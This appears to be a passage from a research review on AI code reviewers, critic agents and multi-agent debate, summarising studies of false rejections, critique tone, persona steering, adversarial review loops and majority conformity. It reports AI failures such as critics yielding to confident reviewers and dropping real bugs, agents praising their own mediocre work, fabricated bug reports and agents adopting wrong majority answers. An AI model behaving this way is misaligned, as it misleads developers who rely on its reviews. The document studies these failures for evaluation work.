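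The prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that followed them decided before writing any explanation. The request itself must have made rejection more likely, perhaps because an instruction to explain and fix a fault implies that there is one. But asking for an explanation made Mistral Small 3.1 more lenient on HumanEval, where its false rejections fell from 35.9% to 31.1% and its mistaken approvals rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

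Most explanations for false rejections made claims about how the program behaved. Of 4,190 explanations, 48.2% alleged a logic error, often without an example to prove it, and another 14.1% relied on unstated requirements. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o also contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected a program that it described as correct in its explanation.

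The researchers reduced false rejections by running the code. If a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they tested both versions and overturned the rejection when the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse. For GPT-4o with the fullest prompt, this reduced false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2% but raised mistaken approvals from 0% to 1.8%. The gain is probably larger than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers used the benchmark's own tests. The procedure still suggests a sensible way to use an over-critical reviewer, since someone can check a proposed fix even when the stated reason is vague.

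### Polite and authoritative critics

A critical tone may also affect the model that receives the review. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model comment on its reasoning. The first model could then revise its answer. The second model did not know the correct answer and judged only whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. Its comments were either polite or authoritative.

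In the maths experiment, where the prompt included a confident but wrong hint, an authoritative critique seemed to work better than a polite one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 95.4% before any critique, 94.4% after a polite one and 98.0% after an authoritative one. However, the published examples differ in more than tone. A polite critic repeated the wrong answer by asking whether the hinted figure meant that the model had missed a setup fee. An authoritative critic pointed out that the model's own steps gave 45 while its conclusion was 50, which is a more useful comment in any tone.

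The maths figures are also inconsistent. The main results show an average gain of about four percentage points after authoritative critiques. But according to the appendix, these critiques corrected 46 wrong answers and made 32 right answers wrong, a net gain of 14 in roughly 3,000 trials, or about half a percentage point.

The comparison on causal questions is better controlled, because Chang and Geng changed only the critique's opening. They tested five models on 226 of these questions with each tone.

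| Tone of critique | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 of 518 (19.3%) | 154 of 612 (25.2%) | 54 |
| Authoritative | 149 of 518 (28.8%) | 188 of 612 (30.7%) | 39 |

Both kinds of critique helped on balance, but the authoritative tone led models to abandon 49 more right answers and correct only 34 more wrong ones. If abandoning a wrong answer counts as a detection and abandoning a right one as a false alarm, d′ falls from 0.20 to 0.06, though that difference could be due to chance. It is clearer that the authoritative tone made models abandon their answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong.

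The results also depend on which model grades the answers. GPT-4o graded those in the table. In a separate comparison of graders, critique helped four of the five models when GPT-4o graded, but only Llama 3.3 when GPT-5.2 did. Most of these models are old, and newer ones may be less likely to yield to harsh criticism. Even so, a developer who adopts a harsh reviewer should check how the author responds to its comments, since a false alarm does more damage when the author accepts it.

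### Expert and doubtful personas

A developer may also tell a reviewer that it is an expert, hoping to make it more knowledgeable rather than stricter. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert prompting lowered five scores for R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, from between 44.1 and 61.2 to between 28.1 and 40.5. Random prompting lowered most of them by about as much. The drop may therefore come more from changing the prompt at all than from the claimed expertise, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be unusually sensitive to such changes.

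Researchers can also give a model a persona without putting a label in the prompt. They add a direction to its internal activity, much as Tsui subtracted one to make models correct more errors. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested this technique, called steering. If h is the list of numbers (activations) at one layer and v is a direction associated with a role, the steered model continues from

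h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. They took the directions from a public library, whose makers had recorded a model's activations while it played a role such as Skeptic, Judge or Devil's Advocate and subtracted those of its default assistant.

In a test of Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions, the user stated an opinion and the model chose whether to agree or disagree. Steering towards Skeptic reduced the rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points in Gemma and 18.1 in Qwen. A direction built specifically from examples of sycophancy reduced it by 8.9 and 20.9 points. The Skeptic direction worked about as well, although it wasn't designed to reduce sycophancy.

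Part of the effect in Qwen may come from steering the model in any direction at all. Steering it in random directions at the same strength also made it less inclined to agree on average, and the effects of the three doubtful roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Role names were also an unreliable guide to which way to steer. Reducing agreement required steering Gemma towards Scientist and Contrarian but Qwen away from them.

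The philosophical questions have no settled answers, so less agreement on them does not show better judgement. Kelkar and colleagues therefore also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It gave the correct fact in all 16 cases with Skeptic or Judge steering, and in 13 with Devil's Advocate steering, where the other three were unclear. This is some evidence that the steered model did not simply reject everything. But the unsteered model also got all 16 right, so the test could not show an improvement. A perfect score on 16 items is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%.

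Steering could act differently from a persona label in a review. A label is text that the model can treat as a sign of what the user wants, and Sharma and colleagues' experiments raised this worry about harsh-critic prompts. Steering adds no such text, and a developer can adjust its strength gradually. But the steering directions come from the model's own performances of these roles, so they may carry over the same habit of objecting to everything. When steered towards Skeptic, Gemma replied to an opinion with "I must respectfully disagree", and Qwen used the same phrase in reply to a false factual claim. Kelkar and colleagues did not compare steering with a label in the prompt or test it on a review task, so there is little evidence for either possibility.

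### Combining a critical role with isolation

None of these studies varies both a critical role and context isolation in the same experiment. The closest is a small experiment by the blogger clementzach, who varied the reviewer's persona and whether the reviewer was the same model that wrote the code. Two inexpensive models from OpenAI and Google solved about 400 short Python problems, then reviewed the solutions as either a cautious, thorough programmer or a creative one with less regard for convention.

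The creative persona had 19% higher odds of detecting a real bug than the cautious one. A reviewer from the same model as the author had 32% lower odds than one from the other model. Neither factor had a detectable effect on how many programs still contained errors after the review and any fixes. This evidence is weak because the post gives an overall recall of 12.1%, while its statistical analysis implies about 30%. The detection analysis also covers only real bugs, so it can't show whether the creative persona was more perceptive or just more willing to object.

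A proper test would have a model write both sound and faulty drafts in real working conversations. Four reviewers would read each draft, two in the original conversation and two in fresh sessions, with one of each pair given the critical role. The simplest prediction from the evidence so far is that the role lowers c in both settings and isolation raises d′ with or without the role. But the two could also interact. In the original conversation, the role might give the model a reason to question a draft it would otherwise defend, as contrary advice did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. In a fresh session, the model would be less inclined to defend the draft, and the role might add only false alarms.

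Detecting such an interaction would take a large sample. With 435 faulty and 435 sound drafts, as in Shahriar and colleagues' main test set, each d′ would have a standard error of roughly 0.1. If the four estimates varied independently, the benefit of the role would have to differ by about 0.4 between the two settings for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

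## Coding systems with a separate reviewer

Many coding systems already combine isolation with a critical role by sending finished work to a fresh session instructed to look for faults. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a second fresh session, a critic that looks for faults in the review. The main agent that writes the code, the reviewer, and the critic all run Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The process has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the code stays fixed. The reviewer reads the task and the code, lists any bugs, and either approves the code or asks for changes. The critic reads the same material and the review, then lists any false bug reports and any bugs the reviewer missed. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer revises the review, and the exchange continues until they agree or reach five rounds.

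The outer loop accepts the code if the reviewer found no flaws and the critic agreed immediately. Otherwise, the main agent edits the code using the agreed review, and a new inner loop starts on the new version. The main agent therefore can't act on an objection before the critic has checked it. The critic's instructions cover false alarms as well as missed faults, unlike a label such as "harsh critic", which only encourages more objections.

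Qiu and Gill compared the system with five simpler methods on 105 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. MARS, the most elaborate of the five, has three reviewers that can't see each other's reviews and a fourth agent that weighs them.

| Method | Agents | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
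| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The percentages correspond to 91 tasks for Adversarial Review, 86 for MARS and 81 for one reviewer. The five-task lead over MARS is too small to rule out chance. Even if Adversarial Review solved every task that MARS solved and five more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. The ten-task lead over one reviewer is more convincing, but it may come from extra attempts at the task rather than from the critic. The main agent edited its code only once with one reviewer, whereas in Adversarial Review it edited the code after every inner loop that found a flaw or involved a disagreement.

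### When the critic gives way

The inner loop can also review code on its own. Qiu and Gill tested it on 100 pull requests from SWE-PRBench, the benchmark on which Kumar found that extra context lowered scores. They used GPT-5.2 to match each method's comments with those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review had the lowest F1, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two independent reviewers.

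Two cases suggest why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug, and GPT-5.2 judged three of the five resulting comments to be fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved a pull request and the critic objected, pointing to a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed. The reviewer replied with a confident argument about the whole file but cited no code. The critic dropped its objection, and the final review left out the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never had to agree with each other, reported the bug.

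Two agents that must agree may do so only because one yields, which Qiu and Gill call false consensus. A developer who sees only the final review could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. False consensus is a form of sycophancy between agents, which also appears in debates among several models.

The researchers' remedy was to rewrite the prompts so that the critic had to choose one of three verdicts:

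- **Agree.** Every reported bug is real and the critic has nothing to add.
- **Disagree, with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts a reported bug. The reviewer then revises or drops that finding.
- **Disagree, with a concern.** The critic states a doubt but can't cite code to support it. The reviewer must either cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

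With these prompts F1 rose to 0.533, the highest score of any method in the comparison.

The three verdicts don't quite fit the case of the lost bug, though, because they mainly govern disputes over bugs the reviewer has reported, and in that case the critic had found one the reviewer missed. A separate line in the new prompt instructs the reviewer to incorporate any missed bug the critic adds. That would have kept the real bug, but it would also admit a speculative addition like the one in the first case, since the line doesn't require evidence. Other new lines tell the reviewer to keep all its findings when the critic agrees, and not to switch to approval just because the critic calls a concern speculative. The improvement could therefore come from the demand for evidence or from a greater reluctance to drop findings. Separate precision and recall figures would help distinguish these explanations,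 but the paper reports only F1.

The 0.533 is also biased upward, because Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests and made no similar revision for the other methods. The lead over two independent reviewers is only 0.03, while in Song's first experiment the F1 of a single procedure varied by more than 0.1 between runs, although on fewer drafts. A fair test would run the revised prompts on pull requests that were not used to revise them. Qiu and Gill also did not use the revised prompts on their other two benchmarks.

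The general idea of tying objections to evidence has better support. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARBITER to judge competitive programs. When they rewarded it for the verdict alone, it almost stopped running tests, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then withheld most of the reward for rejecting a program unless the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Accuracy on a test set with both correct and faulty programs rose from 71.4% before training to 87.4%. The share of faulty programs for which the model found a failing input, measured over two test sets, rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

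Experts also checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses. Its inputs made the program fail in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct and in 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or empty. A failing input is stronger evidence than a citation because anyone can run the program and see the failure, whereas a model can cite a real line of code and misread it.

### Full context for the reviewer and the critic

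For work on whole software projects, Qiu and Gill wrote their procedure as a skill file, a text document of instructions that a coding agent follows by itself. One of its rules is that the reviewer and critic must receive the same full context, which the file defines as the current code change or plan, the project's documentation, related code and any earlier reviews in the same inner loop. The definition does not include the main agent's conversation, and new reviewers and critics start with no memory. Both agents therefore get the material they need to judge the work, without most of the reasoning that produced it.

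The isolation is still incomplete. The main agent writes the prompts for the other two, so it can influence what they look at. In repository tasks, it also first writes a plan explaining the cause of the problem, the proposed fix and the alternatives it rejected, and the reviewer and critic examine this plan before any code exists. The file also recommends continuing the reviewer's session when it replies to the critic. The reviewer then defends a review that appears in its own earlier turn, and Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings of code in that same position.

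The critic is isolated from the author but reads the reviewer's verdict before giving its own. It might find more if it examined the code before reading that verdict. *VeriHarness* (2026) offers some support for keeping checkers apart. Its system uses one agent to resolve disputed claims and another to challenge claims that every candidate answer shares. Scores fell on all five benchmarks when the two agents worked in a single context.

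Qiu and Gill tested the skill file on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Adversarial Review, with the original two-verdict prompts, solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the coding agent without review. The 18-issue lead over no review would be statistically significant if the two methods had different results on fewer than about 80 issues, but Qiu and Gill don't report how many did. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without review. It was also the only method that required a written plan, which could have helped even without a reviewer.

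Two issues show how the critic can help or fail. In a plotting library, a reset erased settings that the user had chosen. The other two methods restored the settings after the reset and failed the tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake, but the critic caught it, and the main agent changed the reset itself. In an astronomy library, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. This was unrelated to the issue, but the critic let the question stand. The main agent made extra changes in response and failed the tests, while the agent without review passed with a smaller patch.

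### Showing the reviewer how the author worked

Qiu and Gill never gave reviewers the main agent's conversation, so their experiments can't show what withholding it achieved. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews with and without this kind of record. It tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A cheaper model acted as critic. It always started in a fresh context, was told to audit the work as a "CRITIC", and could run the code but not change it. It received the task and the coding model's changes in every design, and in half of the designs it also received the trajectory, a record of the coding model's reasoning, messages and actions.

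The table shows how many percentage points each design added to the success rate without review.

| Critic's starting point | Context | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements of the task | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Requirements of the task | Changes and trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Author's assumptions and claims | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Author's assumptions and claims | Changes and trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |

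Showing the critic the trajectory raised scores by about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench, but on SWE-bench Verified it lowered one result and raised the other. In a third test, people compared reviewed and unreviewed work on 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. They favoured the reviewed work by a net 21.2 points when the critic saw only the changes and by 13.2 when it also saw the trajectory. When the critic had to look at the finished product, the gap narrowed, to 23.8 points with only the changes and 21.6 with the trajectory as well. With so few tasks, small differences could be noise.

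This supports isolation less strongly than Khullar and colleagues' results might suggest. One reason may be that the critic was a separate model session instructed to treat every claim in the trajectory as a hypothesis and test it by running the code. A persuasive explanation matters less when the reviewer can see the program fail. The experiment measured whether the author eventually completed the task, so it can't directly show whether the critic's verdicts became more or less accurate.

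The author's reasoning can even help a reviewer decide what to test. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gave a Python library a new way to convert data. The agent wrote that the new code would still apply any custom conversion rules. A reviewer that read this message tested such a rule and found that the new code did not apply it.

Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol as reviewer on 339 pieces of code written by three models. They checked its comments against 882 reference comments, which a model had generated by comparing the code with a known solution. A reviewer with the code change and access to the project recovered 23.0% of the reference comments. Access to the full trajectory raised this to 25.9%, and access to only the user's and agent's messages raised it to 29.0%. The best method recovered 30.4% by first turning the trajectory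 into a list of questions linked to specific events.

Reviewers with the messages covered more of the reference comments while making slightly fewer comments overall (1,890 versus 1,945), so these gains don't seem to come from a greater readiness to object. But the comparison is seriously flawed as a test of isolation, because the reviewers without a trajectory also lacked the user's request, which alone might explain much of the improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where every critic had the task, the benefit of the trajectory was inconsistent.

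### Anthropic's evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system that builds complete applications over several hours without human help. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator tests it. The engineer had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre.

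Moving evaluation to a separate agent helped but did not remove the leniency. In early runs the evaluator identified real problems, then concluded that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The first failure resembles that of Qiu and Gill's critic, which abandoned a real bug, except that here no other agent had argued against the finding. An evaluator can evidently be too lenient even without seeing the author's conversation.

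The engineer corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs, finding verdicts that seemed wrong, and changing its prompt to address them. After several rounds, the evaluator's grading seemed reasonable. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Correcting specific verdicts could improve an evaluator's ability to tell good work from bad, which a general instruction to be harsh would not. However, the account describes only errors in which the evaluator missed or excused faults, and it gives no count of false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come from the evaluator objecting more readily.

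Other parts of the system gave the evaluator better grounds for its verdicts. For visual design, the engineer had it judge pages on four criteria instead of asking whether they were beautiful: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Examples with detailed scores showed the evaluator how to apply these criteria. For applications, the evaluator used Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would. This can reveal faults that are hard to see in code. In a music program, for instance, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

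Before the generator wrote each part of the program, it and the evaluator also set the criteria for completing it. For the level editor of a game-making program, there were 27. The evaluator could then check each criterion without seeing the generator's later reasoning about whether it had met them. But an evaluator that helps to write the criteria may share any oversight in them. If both agents left out a requirement that saved levels can be reopened, the evaluator would have less reason to test that.

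The engineer asked both the whole system and a single agent to build the game-making program. The single agent's game did not respond to the player's input. The three-agent version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer ran each only once, and the planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison can't isolate the evaluator's contribution. In the design experiments, the generator received the same criteria as the evaluator, and its first attempts were noticeably better than an unprompted model's even before the evaluator gave any feedback.

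The evaluator became less important when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. The engineer reduced the evaluator's work to a pass at the end of the build and found it was now unnecessary for tasks the generator could do reliably alone. On harder tasks, the evaluator still caught omissions, such as a recording button that changed state but didn't record anything.

This is to be expected when the author makes fewer mistakes. If a reviewer flags 70% of faulty work and 20% of sound work, 78% of its flags are correct when half of the work is faulty, but only 28% when a tenth is. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the more general point that harnesses, the software that runs an agent, contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these can become outdated as models improve.

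Anthropic later built a similar evaluator into a product. The developer writes criteria, and a grader with its own context checks the agent's work against them and sends back anything that doesn't meet them. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the separate context prevents the agent's reasoning from influencing the grader, and the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The feature combines written criteria, a separate grader and further attempts, so the figure doesn't show how much the separate context contributed.

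### Review or a second attempt

A system with a reviewer usually gives the author another attempt at the task, which may help even if the review is useless. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) therefore argues for comparing methods at equal compute. Three rounds of self-criticism and revision take seven model calls, so the fair comparison is with seven independent attempts and a vote for the most common answer. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the independent attempts did better. An equivalent comparison for Adversarial Review on SWE-bench Verified would match its 4.5-fold token use with several independent fixes. Code patches are rarely identical, though, so choosing among them would require something other than a simple vote.

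Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, measured what a second model contributes when it revises a first model's draft. They tested four conditions and recorded the accuracy of each:

- x₁: the first model answers alone.
- x₂: the second model reviews and improves the first model's draft.
- x₃: the second model answers alone.
- x₄: the second model receives the same review request as in x₂, but with a placeholder that contains no solution.

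The total gain from revision then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part, re-solving, is the gain from having the second model do the task itself. The second, which Ning and colleagues call scaffold, is the effect of the review request and placeholder. The third is the effect of the draft's actual content. The results below cover 1,054 LiveCodeBench problems, where a weaker model wrote the draft and a stronger one revised it.

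| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini, then Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: first model alone | 50.6% | 28.5% |
| x₂: revision of the draft | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| x₃: second model alone | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| x₄: revision of a placeholder | 87.0% | 86.0% |

For the first pair, revision appears to gain 33.3 points. Re-solving adds 10.5 points and the scaffold adds 25.9, while the draft's content subtracts 3.1. In the second pair, the content subtracts 7.9. In both pairs, the stronger model did better reviewing an empty placeholder than the weaker model's real draft. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stronger model kept too much of the draft's faulty structure. When they reversed the roles, strong drafts helped the weaker models by 3.2 and 25.1 points.

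Ning and colleagues think the large scaffold effect arises because a code-shaped placeholder encourages the model to produce a complete program that handles input and output properly. But a cruder placeholder, which did not match the format of the task, worked almost as well (86.4% and 85.1%). The cause may instead be the request to review carefully and correct errors, which was absent when the second model answered alone. Testing that request without a placeholder would help settle the question.

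On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, almost all of the gain came from the reviewer solving the questions again itself. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% when it revised GPT-4o mini's answers and 89.9% when it answered alone, so a developer with access to it would have done at least as well by asking it directly.

These percentages don't transfer directly to Adversarial Review or Anthropic's system, where the reviewer reports faults and the author makes the changes. Adversarial Review also uses the same model for every agent, so there is no stronger model to re-solve the task. Deng and colleagues tested a closer setup, in which GPT-OSS-120B revised contest programs up to eight times, either with no feedback or with ARBITER's verdicts and diagnoses. On the hardest problems, the average score rose from 12.8 to 21.8 with no feedback and to 32.8 with it, so slightly less than half of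 the 20-point gain was available without a review.

A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 69.5 on the easiest of the three groups before revision. Its score fell to 52.4 when it revised without feedback and rose to 95.6 when it revised with ARBITER's feedback. Part of this difference arises because the experiment kept the last revision when there was no feedback, but kept the first version ARBITER accepted when there was. A reviewer can therefore help by identifying sound work, even if its comments don't improve that work.

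Zhang and colleagues' study controls for the effect of a second attempt alone. In some designs, an agent that tried to finish received a false message saying that an automated check had found the task incomplete and that it should keep working. The message named no fault. On SWE-bench Verified, three versions of this empty rejection raised success by 4.1 to 6.2 points, about as much as the real critics did (3.9 to 6.6). On Terminal-Bench, the empty rejections added 2.1 to 6.0 points and the critics 5.9 to 9.5, which suggests that the critics' findings helped there. Real review cost at most 1.25 times as much as unreviewed work, while the empty rejections cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. One likely reason is that a critic can approve finished work, while the empty rejection sends every agent back.

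Depending on the model, the agents changed files in 86% to 96% of the Terminal-Bench runs in which the empty rejection arrived as a user's message. Agents this responsive will also act on a reviewer's false alarms. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub Copilot reviewed pull requests by coding agents that ran on Claude Haiku and Sonnet. Its comments did not significantly change how often either model repaired the 25 defective pull requests, but on the five sound ones, both models edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

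## Debate among identical agents, and debate without names

In multi-agent debate, each agent reads the other agents' answers before revising its own, so it is both an author and a reviewer. The agents may catch one another's mistakes, or they may give in, as Qiu and Gill's critic did when it dropped its report of a real bug. A fair test has to compare debate with a condition in which agents also revise their answers but don't see the others'.

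Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made that comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, using teams of ten copies of one small model. No agent had a role such as critic, so the conditions differed only in what the agents read.

### Ten copies of one small model

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They answered maths problems from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school problems with large, unusual ones, and multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting from MMLU-Hard. Every agent answered alone in the first round, then revised its answer in two more rounds. In a debate, it saw its own previous answer and the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the nine others, with a warning that they might be wrong. In a second condition, the reasoning it saw was about unrelated problems. In self-correction, it saw only its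 own answer.

The table shows the accuracy of each team's vote after the third round and the accuracy of a single agent answering once. Qwen answered 1,017 maths problems. The other five combinations of model and test used 100 questions each, and every figure is an average of three runs.

| Test | Model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
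| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows. Debate was significantly worse than the better of the two alternatives for Qwen and Ministral on both tests, but not for Llama. Ministral's maths result is the most secure because debate scored between 18% and 23% in the three runs, while self-correction scored between 44% and 55%. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard is less secure because one debate run scored 54% and the others 63% and 65%. When the researchers allowed more randomness in the answers, debate was slightly ahead (61.7% against 60.0%).

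On the maths problems, Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its copies' work on the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated text was coherent reasoning and may have contained useful arithmetic. Even so, Qwen gained nothing measurable from reading relevant reasoning.

The gains from self-correction are surprising because Huang and colleagues found that models made their maths answers worse by reviewing them. The gains may be due to the first prompt, which limited agents to four lines. A single Qwen agent with room to work carefully and check its answer scored 43.5% on the maths problems at the first attempt. On MMLU-Hard it scored 66.7%, the same as ten self-correcting agents, using a tenth of the tokens.

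Debating teams used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correcting ones. Nearly all of the extra tokens are input, because each agent reads nine other answers in every revision round. When each Qwen agent saw only two peers, token use per maths problem fell from 18,240 to 8,251, but self-correction used only 5,396 and was still more accurate.

Smaller follow-ups tested two other models. Qwen2.5-32B again did worse in debate than in self-correction on maths (58.6% against 63.0%). Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly worse in debate on maths but better on MMLU-Hard (90.0% against 87.0%, a difference of three questions out of 100).

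### How the teams lost correct answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, a rate reached by Qwen on MMLU-Hard. They define this rate as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the answer most common among its peers in the previous round. The figure probably overstates how often agents did so. Captions elsewhere in the paper describe the measure as counting every agent that matches the majority, whether or not it changed its answer, and 87.2% of the Qwen agents already agreed with their team's most common answer before reading their peers' responses. The maths results are better evidence of conformity, because agreement among Qwen agents reached 83.5% after debate but 73.0% after self-correction, even though the debating teams were less accurate.

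Another measure is the share of correct answers that agents changed to wrong ones in the next round. It was 70.0% for Ministral on maths and between 6.9% and 21.4% in the other five cases. Qwen's agents lost 6.9% of their correct maths answers in debate and 6.2% in self-correction, so their peers made little difference. Conformity doesn't explain Ministral's losses well, because its agents agreed with each other less after debate than after self-correction. Ministral also scored 17 points lower when given unrelated reasoning than in self-correction, so some of the damage seems to come from having more text to read.

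A vote can also discard a correct answer given by only a minority of agents. Ministral's debating teams had at least one correct agent on 53.0% of the maths problems but won the vote on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute such gaps to conformity, but on MMLU-Hard the gaps were wider after self-correction than after debate in all three models. Llama's was 41.7 points after self-correction and 24.3 after debate. A wide gap partly reflects disagreement, since ten agents guessing among four options would include the right answer 94% of the time. Debate narrowed Llama's gap mostly by removing correct answers, leaving at least one correct agent on 69.3% of questions, compared with 89.3% after self-correction.

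### Conformity or persuasion

An agent that ends up agreeing with its peers may have yielded to the majority, followed a good argument, or just answered differently the second time. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these possibilities with five copies of GPT-4o. The agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048. On nearly all of those, each agent answered again in three separate trials, each starting from its first answer. In one trial it saw nothing from its peers, in another it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

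The agents changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from their peers. A study that counts every change during a debate as conformity will therefore include many that would have happened anyway. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

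Of the answers the agent kept in the trial without peers, it switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when it saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Some may still be noise, because an agent that kept its answer in one trial could have changed it in another. The rest can't be due to argument, since the agents saw no reasoning, but they aren't necessarily blind conformity either, because four other answers to a question are evidence about which answer is right.

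Many of the wrong agents had no chance of correction because none of their peers had the right answer. To compare the two directions fairly, Hao and colleagues excluded these agents and adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. For d′ and c in the table below, a corrected answer counts as a detection and an abandoned right answer counts as a false alarm.

| What the agent saw | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | d′ | c |
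|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 33.1% | 24.4% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The agents gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Reading their peers' reasoning made them more willing to switch but no better at judging when to switch. This still helped individual agents on the disputed questions, where most had started out wrong. Their accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. The vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both cases, although debate with full reasoning used 57% more tokens.

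False arguments can also persuade. In a separate experiment, one peer gave GPT-4o a wrong answer to questions on which the model had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases when it came alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were misled less often, but the plausible argument was also the most effective on them (37.2% and 54.4%). Generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer, so only the plausible argument raised the adoption rate in all three models.

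Hao and colleagues also tried an instruction encouraging independence on the fifth of agents most likely to switch. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Like a harsh-critic label, the instruction seems to have shifted a threshold, in this case the one for switching.

### Majorities lost and majorities corrected

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, tracked the majority vote in debates among three copies of one model. A collapse is a debate that turns a correct majority into a wrong one, and a correction is the reverse. How often agents change their answers is a poor predictor of the balance between collapses and corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Claude's panels lost 2.15% of their correct majorities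 and Llama's lost 8.46%.

In 6,525 debates among copies of open models, keeping the first vote would have prevented 251 collapses and lost 804 corrections. Skipping the debate is therefore better only if a collapse is at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction. The corrections don't prove that the peers helped, because the agents might have corrected themselves on their own.

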